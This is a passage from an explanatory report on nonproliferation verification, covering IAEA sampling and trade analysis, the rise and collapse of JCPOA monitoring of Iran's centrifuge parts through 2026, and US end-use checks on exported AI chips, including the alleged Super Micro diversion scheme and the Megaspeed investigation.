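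The samples from Kalaye contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and neither matched Iran's declared stock. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which it had previously said was lost through leaking valves. Iran still maintained that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent, and that the more highly enriched particles therefore came from abroad.

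The particles alone could not show whether this was true. Iran might have brought them in on used equipment, imported enriched uranium, or made it in secret. Later tests found uranium enriched to 36 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*, the IAEA thought the contamination in one room at Kalaye suggested more than trace quantities. The United States alleged that Iran had produced the material itself (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

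Inspectors needed samples from the suspected source to decide between these explanations. Libya's equipment was a useful comparison because some of its older centrifuge parts also carried enriched particles, and at least one casing had been used in the supplier country until 1987. Pakistan at first took its own samples and shared the data, then in May 2005 gave the IAEA centrifuge components to test. The IAEA concluded that Libya's contamination had probably come from foreign equipment, and later that year it said the results also tended to support Iran's explanation for most of its highly enriched particles.

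This detection was possible because Khan had sold Iran second-hand machines. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he had arranged to ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran for about $3 million in cash. If those machines had been new, the baseline samples at Natanz might well have contained no enriched uranium. The experts would still have recognised the design, but Iran would have had much less to explain.

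Swipe samples taken from SCOPE's newly made parts at the factory would have revealed nothing. Inspectors likewise found no uranium on the centrifuge parts left from Libya's early experiments, and Libya said it had never used those parts with uranium gas. New parts can pick up particles from older ones in storage, which may be why some of the unassembled L-2 parts in Libya were contaminated. But inspectors can't rely on a supplier being careless. Even in Iran's case, they found the traces eight or nine years after the shipment that Tahir described.

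### Following the purchases

In 2004 the IAEA set up a small team to analyse nuclear trade. Its analysts look for purchases that don't fit a state's declared programme. They compare the state's declarations and other governments' export reports with invoices, commercial databases, press reports and inspectors' findings. The IAEA later began asking governments to put it in touch with companies that would voluntarily report suspicious enquiries, including those they had refused. Customs records would not show refused enquiries because nothing was shipped.

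A contractor working for the Iranian government tried to buy 4,000 magnets for an advanced centrifuge, according to an IAEA report covered by the Los Angeles Times (2004). At two magnets per machine, that would have been enough for 2,000 centrifuges. The contractor also hinted at much larger orders later, which a Western diplomat put at tens of thousands of magnets and took as a sign of more than a small research project. The enquiry gave inspectors a specific question to ask, but it did not prove that Iran was planning so many machines, since a buyer may exaggerate future orders to get a better price.

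Reports from several companies can also reveal an order that a buyer has split among them. If five firms in different countries each receive the same drawing and a request for 400 valves, none of them has much reason to worry. An analyst who sees all five requests can work out that they total 2,000 valves and check whether they share a telephone number or delivery address.

The analysts depend on cooperation because the IAEA cannot search a bank's records, stop a ship, demand a list of refused export licences or compel a company to hand over its emails. Governments can be slow to help even with nuclear material. Iran imported nearly two tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and the supplier country confirmed the sale only after the IAEA had asked repeatedly.

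A lead from trade data can justify complementary access if the state has an Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2015) counted 78 such visits worldwide in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and checks of facility designs.

The IAEA has published too little about company reports for outsiders to judge how often those reports expose undeclared work. Its investigation of Libya's purchases is better documented and shows mixed success in tracing supplies. By 2008 the agency had identified many of the supply routes, but it still did not know where the network had obtained about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. It had traced the cylinders' route, but the impurities in the gas matched nothing in its databases. Libya was cooperating fully by then, and a state still hiding its programme would be much harder to investigate.

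Malaysia's police had found no Malaysian law that controlled the parts seized from the BBC China. In April 2004, the Security Council dealt with this gap in national laws through *Resolution 1540*, which required every state to prohibit private individuals and groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and equipment. States must have effective controls on exports, transit and trans-shipment, and on services such as financing. These rules apply to trading hubs like Dubai as well as to manufacturing countries.

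The resolution is binding but leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws. The committee that monitors it has no inspectors and relies largely on governments' reports on their legislation. Its records can show that a country has a law on trans-shipment, but not whether customs officers open the right containers. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in 2010, six years after the resolution.

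Under such a law, an official could have asked why a Dubai trading company needed 2,208 identical casings, but only if someone had first noticed the order. SCOPE's managers saw nothing suspicious to report, and the aluminium supplier was selling an uncontrolled product. The designs are even harder to control than the parts. Libya gave the IAEA computer disks with full sets of drawings for both of its centrifuge types, and anyone with a copy of the drawings could take it to another workshop.

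## Iran: monitoring the production of centrifuge parts, 2015–2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed to a milder form of the monitoring that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq. Inspectors would keep a register of centrifuge parts and watch the machines that made them. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme for fixed periods in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA began verifying those limits on 16 January 2016. Before then, Iran did not have to declare workshops that only made components, such as Kalaye Electric.

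### Why rotor tubes and bellows

A centrifuge has far more kinds of parts than inspectors could track, and many of them are ordinary industrial goods. The negotiators chose to monitor two, rotor tubes and bellows, probably because the supply of these parts limits how many centrifuges Iran can build. The IR-1, Iran's basic model, has four tubes joined by three bellows, so 1,000 machines need 4,000 tubes and 3,000 bellows. Casings would be a poorer guide. Libya received thousands of casings from the Khan network but no rotors, so it could not have used them to enrich uranium.

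The equipment that makes these parts is also fairly distinctive. A flow-forming machine squeezes metal into a thin tube over a steel core called a mandrel, while a filament-winding machine wraps carbon fibre around one. The deal's technical annex (published by the EU's diplomatic service as *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*) required Iran to declare every flow-forming machine, filament-winding machine and mandrel it used to make rotor tubes or bellows, and its location. Iran also had to give the IAEA an inventory of all existing tubes and bellows, including those inside assembled centrifuges, and report all later changes. The Additional Protocol does not require such a register.

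If a workshop reported making 40 carbon-fibre tubes in March, inspectors could count and number the tubes and compare the total with the camera recordings of the winding machine. If the machine had run long enough to make 60, they could ask the workshop to explain the difference. Once the tubes were inside centrifuges, inspectors could follow them into storage at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, where the IAEA had the right to monitor the store continuously. A centrifuge could leave the store only to replace one that had failed.

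The production limits made camera monitoring easier. Iran had to use its surplus IR-1s as spares, and it could make new ones only if that stock fell to 500 or below. Even then, it could make no more than the average number that broke each month, which the annex calls the "crash rate". While the stock was above 500, Iran had no permitted reason to run a machine set up for IR-1 rotors, and inspectors can check that a machine is idle more easily than they can check a monthly quota.

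| Measure | Agreed length | Approximate end date |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on making IR-1 centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| UN review of nuclear-related sales to Iran | 10 years from October 2015 | October 2025 |

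The arrangement was much cheaper than the one in Iraq, which cost perhaps $60 million to $75 million a year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that the JCPOA work and Iran's Additional Protocol together cost €10.4 million a year.

Undeclared workshops remained a weakness. The deal let the IAEA ask for access to a suspicious location, but if Iran objected, the procedure could take 24 days, which was ample time to move a winding machine and a few hundred clean tubes. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of all the deal's participants, had seven days to advise, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary. Iran then had three days to act.

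### The procurement channel

The JCPOA covered imports through a separate review, which diplomats called the procurement channel. Under UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, a government needed the Council's approval before it allowed certain nuclear or dual-use sales to Iran.

If a European company wanted to sell carbon fibre to an Iranian maker of gas cylinders, its government would submit a proposal to the Security Council. According to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), the commission then assessed the proposal and sent the Council a recommendation, on which the Council based its decision. A Procurement Working Group of the deal's participants, including Iran, reviewed proposals in detail, but Iran could not approve a sale by itself. The commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) supplied a standard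 application form and an end-use certificate, both optional.

Who could check the goods after delivery depended on which list they were on. Under Annex IV of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it meant to use items on the suppliers' trigger list. For dual-use goods, it had to let the exporting state verify their use, and the Joint Commission could provide experts to help. Any check on the carbon fibre in the example would therefore have been made by the exporter's government, not by the inspectors who were counting rotor tubes.

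Few governments applied to use the procurement channel. By July 2017, 18 months after it opened, the UN Security Council (2017) had received 18 proposals and approved 12. Three were pending, and the applicants had withdrawn the other three. A decision took about 46 days. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, ten proposals from the first five months of 2017 were for goods on the dual-use list, and two of those were only for taking goods to Iran temporarily for an exhibition.

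The channel was briefly busier in 2018. In one reporting period, the working group reviewed 13 proposals from three states, according to the UN Security Council (2018). In the next, it reviewed five from a single state and recommended that the Security Council disapprove one left from earlier. Together, the reported figures come to about three dozen proposals by the end of 2018, excluding the second half of 2017. By comparison, the UN's unit for Iraq had received about 50 notices from the country in roughly six months, although Iraq was under a far tighter embargo.

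The United States announced on 8 May 2018 that it was leaving the deal, and it stopped attending the working group. The other members kept meeting. Sekeris (2025) reported in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* that they had held 99 meetings by May 2025 and had no proposals left to review.

Because the channel received few applications, it gave inspectors little information about what Iranian industry was importing. The small number does not prove that Iran was buying in secret, since American sanctions had deterred many lawful sellers and their banks. But Elana Delozier, writing for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that the UN's reports of December 2018 also covered suspicious activity outside the channel. Smugglers, like the sellers of the gyroscopes bound for Iraq, had no reason to report anything to the UN.

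The dates in the table would also have left a gap from October 2025 to January 2036, when the IAEA would still have been monitoring Iran's declared production of rotors but no UN body would have been reviewing sales of the machines and materials needed to make rotors elsewhere.

### How the IAEA lost track of the parts

For more than three years, the IAEA verified that Iran was carrying out its commitments. From 8 May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, Iran dropped them one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing the rest, including the Additional Protocol, which it had been applying provisionally. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, but they lost their right to monitor the component workshops.

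At first the damage looked reversible. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras in the workshops continued to record while Iran kept the footage. If the governments revived the deal, inspectors could watch it and update their register.

That plan soon failed at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made several kinds of centrifuge component. In June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the building and destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. The agency could not obtain that camera's recording, and Iran then removed the other cameras.

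On 12 September 2021, during a visit by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the monitoring equipment and replace its memory cards. The next day Grossi told the Board of Governors that Iran had not responded to earlier requests for access to the equipment, and that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined", according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. By 22 September inspectors had serviced the equipment everywhere except the Karaj workshop. Iran's envoy said the agreement did not cover Karaj because it was still under "security and judicial investigations", Crisis Group reports. The IAEA called Iran's refusal a breach of the agreed terms (JNS, *Iran reneges on agreement to let nuclear inspectors service monitoring equipment*).

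Iran suspected that saboteurs had used information about the Karaj workshop, and it may have kept cameras out for that reason. Inspectors still could not tell how many parts the workshop had made while it was unmonitored. Karaj was only one of several workshops, but without its count, inspectors could not determine the total for the country.

In 2022 Iran closed the Karaj workshop and moved its machines to a hall in the underground enrichment plant at Natanz (The Business Standard, *Iran set up centrifuge-parts workshop underground at Natanz, IAEA says*). That June it removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

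Monitoring partly resumed on 2 and 3 May 2023, when inspectors put cameras in workshops at Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows, according to Frazier's *Letter dated 30 June 2023 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2023). But the IAEA's reports still gave February 2021 as the last time it had verified component manufacturing. Frazier adds that even if Iran resumed all its commitments, the agency expected to need "a new baseline", with fresh declarations and extra records to cover the gap.

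### Why a later count cannot close the gap

An inspector who knows everything that has happened to the rotors since the last count can work out how many spares should remain:

remaining spares = opening spares + production − net installation − breakage

Net installation is the increase in the number of centrifuges in the plants. If a new machine replaces a broken one, that number stays the same, and the lost rotor counts as breakage.

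Suppose Iran had 1,000 spare rotors when monitoring stopped. Inspectors return years later and find 9,000 more centrifuges in the plants and 500 spare rotors in storage. Iran says it made 10,000 rotors and that 1,500 broke. The declared figures balance, because 1,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 − 1,500 = 500. The table compares this account with two others that would look the same to inspectors counting at the declared sites.

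| | Iran's account is true | Iran understated production | Iran overstated breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening spares | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual production | 10,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Net installation | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Actual breakage | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Spares that exist | 500 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Spares that inspectors find in the store | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hidden spares | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

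Before 2021 the cameras gave inspectors a separate check on production, so they could subtract the rotors they had counted from the number made and see whether any were missing. Without that check, they have at least two unknowns, production and the hidden stock, and any number of hidden rotors would fit the count if production had been higher by the same number. Counting the store more carefully doesn't help, because the 500 rotors there are genuine.

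The uncertainty about how many rotors Iran made grows with time. About 52 months passed between the end of the monitoring in February 2021 and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran would have had to average 192 rotors a month to make 10,000 in that period, and 250 a month to make 13,000. A workshop manager could easily explain away the difference of 58 a month, but it would add up to enough rotors for 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's declared plants held a little over 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades just before the attacks, so 3,000 would fill about 18 cascades of average size.

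Inspectors could narrow the range by comparing purchases of carbon fibre and maraging steel with the declared output, reading the workshops' production logs, interviewing staff, and watching any surviving recordings from before June 2022. They could also ask to see broken rotors. But the operator controls most of this evidence, and fragments of carbon fibre are difficult to count. The resulting estimate might have a margin of error of hundreds or thousands of centrifuges.

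In its September 2025 report, the IAEA wrote that the loss of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but it did not expect to restore its knowledge of centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) highlighted both statements. The IAEA had a recent, well-measured figure for the uranium, which it lacks for rotors, and it knew which plants could have added to the stock. If inspectors returned and found the same quantity at the same enrichment, they would recover most of the lost knowledge about the uranium.

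### Attacks, suspended cooperation and the return of sanctions

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The strikes also hit component workshops. The IAEA judged from satellite images that they had hit a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, destroyed two buildings at Karaj, and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan.

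The strikes probably reduced Iran's ability to make centrifuges, but they also made the balance harder to calculate. Until June 2025 inspectors could count the machines in the enrichment plants. After the strikes, more than 20,000 machines were in halls that the IAEA believed to be badly damaged and could not enter. Nobody outside Iran could say how many had broken, or whether Iran had since taken usable parts out of the wreckage. Satellite images could not show whether the winding machines were still in the workshops when the bombs fell.

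The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records the attempts to restore cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. On 20 November the Board of Governors adopted a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium and its "inventories of centrifuges and related equipment". The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Araghchi blamed the resolution, but an IAEA report eight days earlier had said that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

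Meanwhile, the UN sanctions had returned, in the view of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Resolution 2231 allowed a participant in the deal to complain of serious non-performance, after which the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. The three governments started this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025, and the Council adopted no such resolution in time. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that China, Iran and Russia called the move legally void and said that Resolution 2231, with all its restrictions, had expired on 18 October.

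The three European governments regard the older, stricter UN resolutions as binding again, while Russia and China recognise no UN restrictions on nuclear-related sales to Iran. The procurement channel ended under either view. Russia and China still have national export controls and belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group's guidelines are not legally binding. The disagreement matters because China is a very large producer of machine tools and carbon fibre, which an undeclared rotor workshop would need.

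The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA reported that its inspectors had recently been able to visit only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency had lacked access to the component and assembly workshops since February 2021, so it could not provide "any information" on the number of centrifuges in Iran or say whether Iran was still making them.

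Inspectors could not see the uranium either. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent in June 2025. That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran had described the tunnels two decades earlier as a possible store for nuclear material in case of military strikes. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran refused.

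Losing track of both the centrifuges and the enriched uranium is worse than losing track of either alone, because a small undeclared enrichment plant would need both. Uranium at 60 per cent has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade. There is no public proof that such a plant exists, but inspectors can no longer rule it out by accounting for either the centrifuges or the uranium.

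Declaring a site can be of little use if inspectors cannot visit it. Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that by November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

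In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), its first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November that proposed "incremental steps" towards inspectors' return to the other sites. Iran replied that normal inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening it.

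At the Board's meeting later in November, Russia and China supported that condition and asked for credible guarantees against further attacks. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, had urged the country's leaders on 12 November to consider leaving the NPT. Leaving would end the legal basis for the few inspections that remain.

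### Defenders and critics of the monitoring

Defenders of the deal can point to its first years as evidence that the method worked until governments abandoned the agreement. The IAEA watched a state with a long record of concealment make centrifuge parts, and the agency has not accused Iran in any public report of diverting rotor tubes or bellows from the register while the monitoring lasted. When Iran broke the limits, it did so openly and inspectors reported it. Iran makes a similar argument. According to a letter summarised by Frazier, it regarded its steps as a lawful response to the American withdrawal and promised to reverse them once the harm to Iran had been put right.

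Critics reply that the monitoring was meant to last 20 years but ended after five. Iran could switch off the cameras, so it had no need to hide activity from them. UN sanctions did not return until four and a half years after the monitoring ended, and by then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The register also covered only the workshops and machines that Iran had declared.

The defenders are right that the monitoring was sound, and its end gave governments a clear public warning. But the critics' objection about consent is more serious for centrifuge parts than for nuclear material. After the inspectors left, their careful count of February 2021 became less useful every month, and no later agreement can fully make up for what they missed.

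The deal could have limited that damage by requiring Iran to destroy most of its surplus centrifuges, along with the machines it did not need for permitted work. Iran would then have had to rebuild before it could expand, and inspectors would have had a smaller range of possible stocks to consider. Instead, the deal let Iran keep the surplus centrifuges in monitored storage at Natanz, where they served as spares and would remain available if the deal collapsed. Iran would probably have demanded more in return for destroying them, since they were also its insurance against the other side's withdrawal.

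## End-use checks on exported goods and their record with AI chips, to 2026

US officials checking on exported goods have much weaker rights than the IAEA had in Iran. They visit a particular buyer about a particular transaction, need consent to enter, and leave no seals or cameras behind. BIS makes these end-use checks for all the dual-use goods it controls, which since 2022 have included the most powerful AI chips.

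### Two kinds of visit

BIS makes a pre-licence check while considering an export application, to find out whether the foreign buyer is genuine. It makes a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive, to confirm that they are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as agreed.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the process. A specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky transactions, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. On site, the officer looks for the goods, compares their use with the terms of any licence and collects evidence. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor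 in the United States makes the final decision.

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff must do next | Russia and Belarus checks, fiscal years 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
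| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused access or could not be found | Put the parties on the watch list and nominate them for BIS's public Unverified List | 94 |

About one check in five was unfavourable or incomplete. This is not an estimate of how often exports are diverted, because specialists chose these transactions for their risk. A favourable rating also applies only to the day of the visit. The buyer could ship the goods elsewhere a week later, and BIS would have no camera recording or broken seal to reveal it.

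US officers can't force their way into a foreign warehouse. If the buyer refuses a check, BIS can make it harder for the buyer to get American goods in future. The United States may also tighten restrictions on companies whose own government blocks the checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. These restrictions are a serious threat to a manufacturer that needs American parts every year, but they matter much less to a trading company that was set up for one large order and can be closed afterwards.

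### Checks, officers and audits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check.

Export control officers, stationed at US embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of the visits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* reports that a BIS official counted 11 of them in nine locations, though the number may have changed since. Eleven officers would each have had to complete about 147 checks in 2025, or nearly three a week, on goods ranging from machine tools to microchips. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* reports that BIS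 has asked for money to station 40 more officers abroad.

Special agents and other government staff make the remaining visits. When GAO examined checks on exported firearms, it found that BIS had no guidance for the trade officials who carried out some of the checks, so BIS could not be confident that these officials were qualified and impartial.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second review, on China and Hong Kong. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, against some 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports were presumably harmless, and BIS chooses its targets, so a smuggler's real chance of a visit may be much higher. But BIS clearly has to know which shipments to check, because if it chose at random, a smuggler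 who sent 100 shipments would have less than a 1 per cent chance of even one check.

The auditors found 99 of the 642 verifications still open in BIS's records. Staff had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialists had not rated the results and passed them on, and half of these cases had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not opened an investigative lead in five cases and had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list in 13. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the case system cannot send reminders. BIS agreed to improve its supervision but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, because the audit covered only one part of it.

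These failures are easy to fix, and the 23 missed checks concerned goods worth only $1.75 million. The weaknesses in how BIS picks its targets probably matter more for AI chips. In the audit on Russia, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked at transactions from the previous 12 months, another at transactions up to five years old, and none had formally assessed the risks in their region. Checking an old shipment can work for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but a pallet of servers can be in another country within days.

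### Why AI chips are hard to follow

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in question, but it often does not sell them directly to the company that will use them. A server maker builds the chips into complete machines, which it may sell to a distributor, a reseller or a cloud company. Each seller has to know its own customer, but may know little about whoever that customer sells to. The components made for Libya passed through a similar chain, but AI chips, unlike those components, can be recognised by everyone in the trade.

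It was also hard to tell whether large orders from Southeast Asia were legitimate. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Companies were building data centres there. Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to send such chips to these four countries unless the chips were for a company with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country such as China. BIS therefore usually had no licence application to prompt a pre-licence check.

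Chinese companies may not have needed to move many of the chips to use them. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared to be free to rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. An officer visiting that data centre might have found every chip in its declared rack, even if a customer in Shanghai was using them. Counting chips cannot detect this use, which resembles the misuse of declared nuclear equipment more than its removal.

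### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has estimated the cumulative total by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

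CNAS counted chips smuggled in one year, while Epoch AI added up several years and weighted the chips by computing power. Nvidia's newer B200 does more than twice as many calculations a second as an H100, so Epoch AI's total can rise quickly even if smugglers move the same number of chips. If the 140,000 chips in the CNAS median were all equal to H100s, Epoch AI's range would leave the equivalent of between 150,000 and almost 1.5 million H100s for the other years. The two estimates are compatible, but their ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence that either is right.

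Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled are inferences from partial evidence. An analyst can scale up from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, but the result then depends heavily on a guess about how many smugglers nobody has caught. An analyst can also compare the chips shipped to a region with the data centres there that could use them. A gap may indicate smuggling, but the chips may instead be in storage or in a building that the analyst has missed. End-use checks could in principle supply a better figure if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited a random sample of buyers each year and published the results. BIS targets suspicious transactions, however, so the results of its checks cannot be extrapolated to all buyers.

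Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would fill about 36,000 servers with eight H100s each. One visit can cover many servers, but BIS made only 1,786 post-shipment visits in 2025 across all types of controlled products.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The account below is the prosecutors', from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and has not been tested at trial.

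A company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Many were assembled in the United States. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repackaged and sent to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had a licence for this.

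The prosecutors do not give the number of chips. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000 to $500,000, which is a rough assumption, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers with 8,000 to 14,000 chips. One scheme would then have moved about as many chips in three weeks as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024, so that low end looks implausible if the allegations are true.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. For a company audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas set out where the real servers were supposed to be. Some of the replicas later appeared in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, before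 a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December.

The Justice Department describes this as "an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection and does not claim it succeeded. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS has not published the rating it gave the check. BIS co-led the criminal investigation with one other agency, and the indictment came about three months after the visit, so its officers may already have been suspicious when they arrived.

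Whatever the officers concluded, a visual check of AI servers is weak evidence because it shows only that objects with the right shape and labels are in the room. Nuclear inspectors can expose a dummy fuel assembly with a radiation detector, but an idle server emits no comparable signal. An inspector would need to select some of the servers, have them switched on, and confirm with the manufacturer's records that the chips inside are the ones that were sold. This takes longer than a visual check and is awkward in a warehouse without enough power and cooling. The inspector could also ask why a company would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers in a warehouse.

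The visit also came late. By December 2025, about seven months had passed since the three weeks in which the largest documented shipments allegedly left, so even a perfect inspection could only have discovered a loss after the fact.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the broad outline of the scheme much more credible, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current leaders did not know about the scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore is investigating possible false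 declarations in server purchases and has complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which disputes this.

Other prosecutions suggest the case is not isolated. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China. In early October US prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of servers there. If insiders at the supplier are involved, as prosecutors in New York and Taiwan allege, they can approve the buyer's false statements themselves.

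### The visit to Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was an important buyer of Nvidia's chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The US government disclosed this in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*; The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026).

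Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month. The US government did not publicly restrict the company until 23 November 2026, some 17 months after the visit, when BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by the US export regulations, and BIS will normally refuse it.

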